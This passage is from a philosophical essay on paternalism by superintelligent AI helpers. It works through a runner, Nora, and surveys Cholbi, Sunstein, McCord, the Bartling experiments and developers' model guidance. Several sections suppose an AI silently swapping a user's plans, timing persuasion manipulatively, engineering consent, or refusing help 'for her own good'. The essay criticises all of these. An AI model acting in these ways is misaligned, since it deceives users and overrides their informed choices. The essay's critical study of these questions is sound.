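| Silent repair | Puts easier sessions under the old names | There is no need to consult her, or she can't handle the truth | No, because she doesn't know about it |

The later forms are generally more intrusive, but a form can also be wrong because it doesn't suit the mistake. A delay might help with the concert tickets, but it wouldn't help Nora's knee, because she will still believe the false claim about knees tomorrow. If she kept a gentler default, it would protect her knee but wouldn't correct her belief.

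Blocking is more forceful than silent repair, but silent repair may be worse. If the machine blocks the plan, Nora can ask why, argue, or copy the sessions onto paper. If it secretly swaps the sessions, her knee gets better and she concludes that hard running works. She may then recommend the plan to a friend with the same problem, and the machine would have to either deceive the friend too or admit what it did. Cholbi counts even withholding information for someone's benefit as paternalism, because the person who withholds it is trying to control what the other does.

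### When giving reasons is still paternalistic

Telling Nora the truth usually escapes the charge of paternalism. Cholbi argues that sincerely offering someone reasons gives her a chance to show that she can respond to them, which expresses at least minimal confidence in her. A bribe doesn't do this. If the machine offered Nora €50 to drop the plan, she could turn it down, but the money would be a reason unrelated to her knee. Cholbi thinks such an offer is paternalistic if it comes from a low opinion of her reasoning.

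Cholbi adds that a willingness to persuade is evidence of respect but not proof of it, since someone may use reasons just because they are convenient. A machine might reason with Nora as long as reasons worked on her, and try something else when they stopped.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering reasons can itself be paternalistic when the persuader is motivated by distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make. Cholbi accepts this and stresses timing and tone. A persuader can give someone many relevant reasons while subtly pressing her to decide quickly, leaving her no chance to work out for herself what they amount to. Suppose Nora is comparing two plans when the machine lists eleven studies and reminds her that her free trial ends at noon. Even though every study may be sound, she has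 little time to think about them.

Philosophers who agree that persuasion can be objectionable disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) rejects Tsai's view that such persuasion undermines the value of the person's life, and argues that it is wrong because it goes against her will. If so, it matters whether Nora wants the machine's opinion. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own understanding. That fits the eleven studies quite well, since the machine cut short an inquiry Nora had already begun.

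An adviser that is always present is much more likely to comment at a bad time. Nora's friends are usually elsewhere when she makes a choice, so she has often thought about it by the time they comment. The machine could comment on every choice as she began to make it. She would then never notice a mistake for herself, however polite and accurate the comments were.

An adviser that is almost always right creates a different problem. Suppose that when Nora and the machine disagree about a fact, the machine is right 99 times out of 100, and she knows it. Once it tells her that the plan is harmful, she should be about 99% sure before she hears any evidence, and the evidence can raise her confidence by only one point. She is free to ignore the advice, but doing so would hardly ever be sensible, so in practice she would defer to the machine rather than weigh its reasons.

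This matters less for facts about knees than for questions about what is worth doing. Believing a reliable source is reasonable, and patients do it with good doctors. But if Nora came to trust the machine's opinion of her marathon as she trusts its facts, she could adopt its ends without examining them. The machine could reduce this danger by keeping such opinions to itself unless she asked. When there was no hurry, it could also wait, or show her the evidence and let her draw the conclusion.

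Avoiding the problem by never arguing with Nora would be a mistake. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats trying to change someone's mind about a moral matter as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. A machine that quietly arranged her life to spare her an argument would deny her that recognition.

### Whether people would inform a stranger or restrict them

Most people seem to care a good deal about the form of a correction. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which more than 14,000 Americans decided whether to step in when a stranger was about to make a mistake about means. The stranger could take $4 or a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The strangers preferred the $4 when they knew the true odds, but they had the odds wrong and were going to gamble. The participants knew all of this, so they didn't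 have to guess what the stranger wanted.

Some participants could take the choice away and give the stranger the $4, while others could reveal the correct odds and leave the choice open. The stranger would end up with the $4 either way, so participants who cared only about the result should have stepped in equally often. In the first experiment, with 8,004 participants, about 87% were willing to give the information but only about 32% to take the choice away.

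The cause of the mistake hardly mattered. When the stranger had miscalculated the odds, 33.5% of participants took the choice away, compared with 30.0% when the stranger had received false information. These cases differ under Quong's definition of paternalism, because only the miscalculation reflects badly on the stranger's abilities. Republicans and other participants also behaved similarly.

Perhaps fewer people took the choice away only because many thought the gamble was better. To test this, Bartling and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,033 new participants. This time 82.5% gave the information and 35.4% took the choice away. Another group had to pick the $4 or the gamble for the stranger and could not let the stranger decide, and 69.8% picked the $4. So about half of those who thought the stranger would be better off with the $4 were still unwilling to impose it.

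Bartling and colleagues estimate from these figures that 34.4% of people would inform the stranger but not restrict them, and 35.4% would be willing to do either. Another 17.5% would do neither, apparently because they thought the gamble was better for the stranger. The remaining 12.7% would reveal the odds even though they would have picked the gamble themselves, which suggests they valued an informed choice for its own sake.

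The experiment involved decisions about a few dollars, and someone who wouldn't take away a gamble might well take away a plan that could ruin a knee. A survey also can't settle whether a correction is disrespectful. But the experiment is evidence that people other than philosophers object to forcing people to do what they would want anyway.

### Asking for help in advance

If Angus had asked his brother Malcolm to buy up the cigarettes, he would have had no complaint. Consent makes this difference, Cholbi explains, because when someone agrees to an intervention, the judgement behind it is partly her own, so the helper isn't replacing her judgement. Cholbi applies this even to force, as with the Ulysses contracts that psychiatric patients sometimes sign to authorise treatment during a later episode when they may resist it.

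Suppose Nora tells the machine in January to block any plan that would damage her knee, and in March she finds a hard plan that she likes. If she can cancel the instruction at once, the block is little more than a warning. A warning is enough to deal with a false belief, but it would be less useful against impulsive spending, since she would cancel a block on spending as soon as she got excited. But if she can't cancel the instruction at all, the machine enforces her January judgement over her March one, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

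She could instead decide in January that cancelling will take two days. The delay would then be part of her own plan for managing herself, so it wouldn't carry the same implication as one the machine imposed.

Consent doesn't excuse every correction. Cholbi notes that a person who has consented may still have been deceived or manipulated. A superintelligence could probably get most people to agree to most things by choosing the right moment and words, so their agreement would mean little if the machine had set out to obtain it. A narrow permission, such as "Move my payments so that I don't go overdrawn", is also much better evidence of what someone wants than a general one, such as "fix my mistakes". If Nora permits repairs without notice, she needs a record of them that she can read, because otherwise she can't tell whether to withdraw the permission.

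Having the machine make people choose for themselves may not avoid these difficulties, because requiring a choice can itself be paternalistic. *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (Sunstein, 2017) points out that some people choose not to choose. They may be busy, know little about the subject, or dislike being responsible for the result. An institution that makes them choose anyway, because it thinks choosing is good for them, overrides that decision.

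This is awkward for anyone who wants the machine to withhold help so that people keep in practice. If Nora asks it to pick her insurance and it refuses because the struggle will improve her, its reason is paternalistic. One could reply that refusing to help her doesn't interfere with her, just as a friend who declined to pick her insurance wouldn't be restricting her. That reply is weaker when the machine could do the job with no effort and refuses only for her own good.

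Sunstein prefers what he calls simplified active choosing, which asks people to choose but lets them take a default instead. He accepts that deciding not to choose can be a mistake, for example when someone gives too much weight to the trouble of learning about pensions now and too little to the later benefit. He also allows an exception when the decision amounts to giving up one's freedom. Letting a machine pick an insurance policy clearly doesn't amount to that, but permanently handing over every future decision might.

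### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argues that "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose, could save consumers money and time and improve their health and safety. The engines would make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to make choices that harm them later. Because consumers care about different things, he wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a lot of freedom.

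Sunstein gives the engines a larger role in *Brave New World?* (2025). The law might authorise or even require them, and they might consider the costs that people impose on others and nudge or require consumers to do the same. *Liberal AI* (2026) connects the proposal to Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended free choice partly because people usually know their own circumstances best. Sunstein thinks an engine could respect people's autonomy and dignity because it could supply the knowledge they lack and still let them decide.

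His safeguards deal mainly with bad engines. He warns that self-interested or badly informed people might control the engines, and that the engines might deceive or manipulate people or have biases, including some that humans don't have. He therefore calls for legal safeguards as well as freedom of choice. A benevolent superintelligence would avoid most of these dangers.

However, a superintelligence would also weaken one of Sunstein's reasons for preferring nudges to force. Sunstein thinks people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but supporters of nudges might accept bans if the evidence is very strong. A superintelligence would have very strong evidence about most of Nora's means mistakes. If her freedom to refuse depended on the helper's uncertainty, she would lose it in most of those cases. To protect that freedom, Sunstein would have to rely more on dignity and autonomy, and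 less on the argument that the chooser knows best.

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord objects that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. He distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which involves setting the standards for deciding what to want. An engine can increase a person's agency while reducing her autonomy, because it has to classify each of her departures from the ideal as a bias or a preference.

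McCord thinks this effect grows over time. Each recommendation a person accepts influences what she wants next, until her wants match the engine's recommendations. The better the engine performs, the more sense it makes to defer to it, and the less she uses her own judgement. The process feels to her like improvement. McCord adds that a manipulative engine can easily exploit people who have learned to defer to a good one.

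As evidence, McCord cites a 2025 study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams without it. The study supports the claim that help can replace learning, but it doesn't show that people lose the ability to decide what matters to them, which is the larger loss McCord fears. He also predicts that a generation raised on choice engines will never develop that ability. This seems too strong, since they could still develop it in matters where they didn't use the engines.

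The argument about converging wants is harder to answer. Sunstein could reply that friends, books and adverts also influence what people want. But Nora's friends disagree with one another, and a single machine that advised her on everything would push her in one direction. Laws against deception wouldn't help, because nobody would have deceived her. It would help more if she could consult several independent advisers, or if the machine regularly showed her good alternatives to the life it expected her to want.

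### What developers tell their models

AI companies already give their models guidance on paternalism. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and to care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

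Two of their examples concern computer code. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. A machine that treated Nora like this would tell her the truth about her knee without being asked, then leave the plan alone rather than silently repair it.

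Askell and colleagues also say that relying on the model is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, whereas someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. This is sensible, but when the user hasn't said anything, the model has to predict what a more reflective version of that user would endorse. This is a version of the problem that Kim raised with the ideally rational boxer.

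In the April 2025 version of its published guidance, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) preferred to make as many instructions as possible easy for users to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't train models to obey only the instructions it thinks are good for society, because that would put the company in the position of judging morality at a very broad level.

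OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, including human agency, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added a default on agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

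Strengthening people's ability to choose can conflict with respecting what they choose, as Sunstein's point about forced choice suggests. For example, a user may want an answer without being taught how to reach it. A model can usually avoid the conflict by giving the answer and offering to explain it.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) discusses the more ambitious aim of building AI that actively helps people flourish. The team, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that this aim could become paternalistic if a system has hidden views about the good life and pushes people towards a narrow set of values. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which people ask for help in acting on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals or enforces them.

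Nora asked for something close to consented guidance when she told the machine to protect her knee. The distinction works well for her because she gave a clear instruction about a definite goal. It doesn't settle what to do for people who never give an instruction, or who withdraw one just when it was meant to apply. It also doesn't settle which wish is the higher-order goal when a person wants both a long life and a risky one. Laukkonen and colleagues don't claim to offer a full solution.

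### Limits on how the machine may correct people

Correcting people only on request would avoid most of the insult, but it would miss mistakes Nora doesn't suspect, such as the one about her knee. A standing request solves much of this problem. She could tell the machine to warn her about anything likely to injure her, and to mention prices only when she stands to lose more than €20. She would then be setting her own minimum-stakes rule, which would keep the warnings from piling up.

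Another possible limit, which Feinberg's soft paternalism already implies, is that the machine must try informing people before it stops them. This rule protects Nora only if the machine treats an informed refusal as final. Suppose she reads the evidence about her knee and keeps the plan because this may be her last marathon. If the machine took her refusal as proof of irrationality and blocked the plan, it would have informed her only as a step toward forcing her.

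The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that designers make a superintelligence humble, cautious and multilateral. His main concern is the risk that AI will destroy humanity, but the proposal also applies to paternalism. A humble machine would take seriously the chance that it was wrong, much as a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students can accept that one of them might be right about a passage. It could stay humble by imagining another superintelligence that disagreed with it. A cautious machine would take small steps and wait to see how people reacted, and a multilateral one would seek others' approval before acting.

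Humility helps most with questions about ends, where the machine might be wrong about what Nora values. It helps much less with her knee, because the machine has no good reason to doubt that her plan is harmful. Caution and multilateralism are more useful there. Schwitzgebel thinks a cautious agent will often refrain from doing what it believes is best when that would be disruptive. A machine that needed Nora's approval to change her plan would have to ask even when it was certain.

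Schwitzgebel also imagines a superintelligence inspired by Daoism that would view humans as a nature lover views wild animals, letting them live their sometimes painful lives without paternalistic interference. A reader, Jared Harris, replied that this attitude could slide into invisible manipulation, with people believing they did everything themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Wardens who love animals sometimes manage them without their knowing it, so respect for Nora has to include dealing with her openly.

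A different approach is to improve the conditions in which people choose and then leave them alone. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, worries about help so strong that results no longer depend on people's own choices, and about help so reliable that people stop making an effort. In his example, an AI predicts that someone will earn $999,750 and wants them to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives them the missing $250. This looks like a tiny intervention. But if the person had been going to earn nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given them the whole million. If E is what they earn, and E is below a million, they end up with

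E + (1,000,000 − E) = 1,000,000,

whatever they do. Another AI gives them a flat $1,000,000 and leaves, so they end up with 1,000,000 + E. It gives far more help, but every dollar they earn still makes a difference. Yudkowsky thinks it interferes less with their life.

The example helps explain why a machine that corrects every mistake about means is troubling. Such a machine, like the AI that makes up the missing money, gives Nora the same result whether she chooses well or badly. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that this makes the value of help depend on how the helper reached its decision as well as on what it did. He accepts this, because people can reasonably care both about steering their own lives and about where they end up.

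His tentative solution is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because everyone knows that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals. In Nora's case, the machine might develop a treatment that heals injured knees in a month, or persuade banks to wait three days before charging for an overdraft. She could still follow a bad plan, but she would suffer less for it, and the machine wouldn't have judged her.

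Such rules might be hard to keep simple. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that good rules might be complicated enough to need an intelligence to run them, and Yudkowsky concedes that no single person can know all of modern law. A superintelligence could also foresee what each person would do under each rule. It might pick a three-day grace period because Nora's salary arrives two days after her transfer goes out, and it would then be correcting Nora personally through a rule that looks general. To avoid this, it would have to choose rules without using its predictions about particular people, and outsiders would find it hard to check that it had.

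General rules also can't prevent every serious mistake. A law requiring safe bridges might have spared Mill's traveller the danger, but if he is about to step onto a rotten one, someone still has to warn him.
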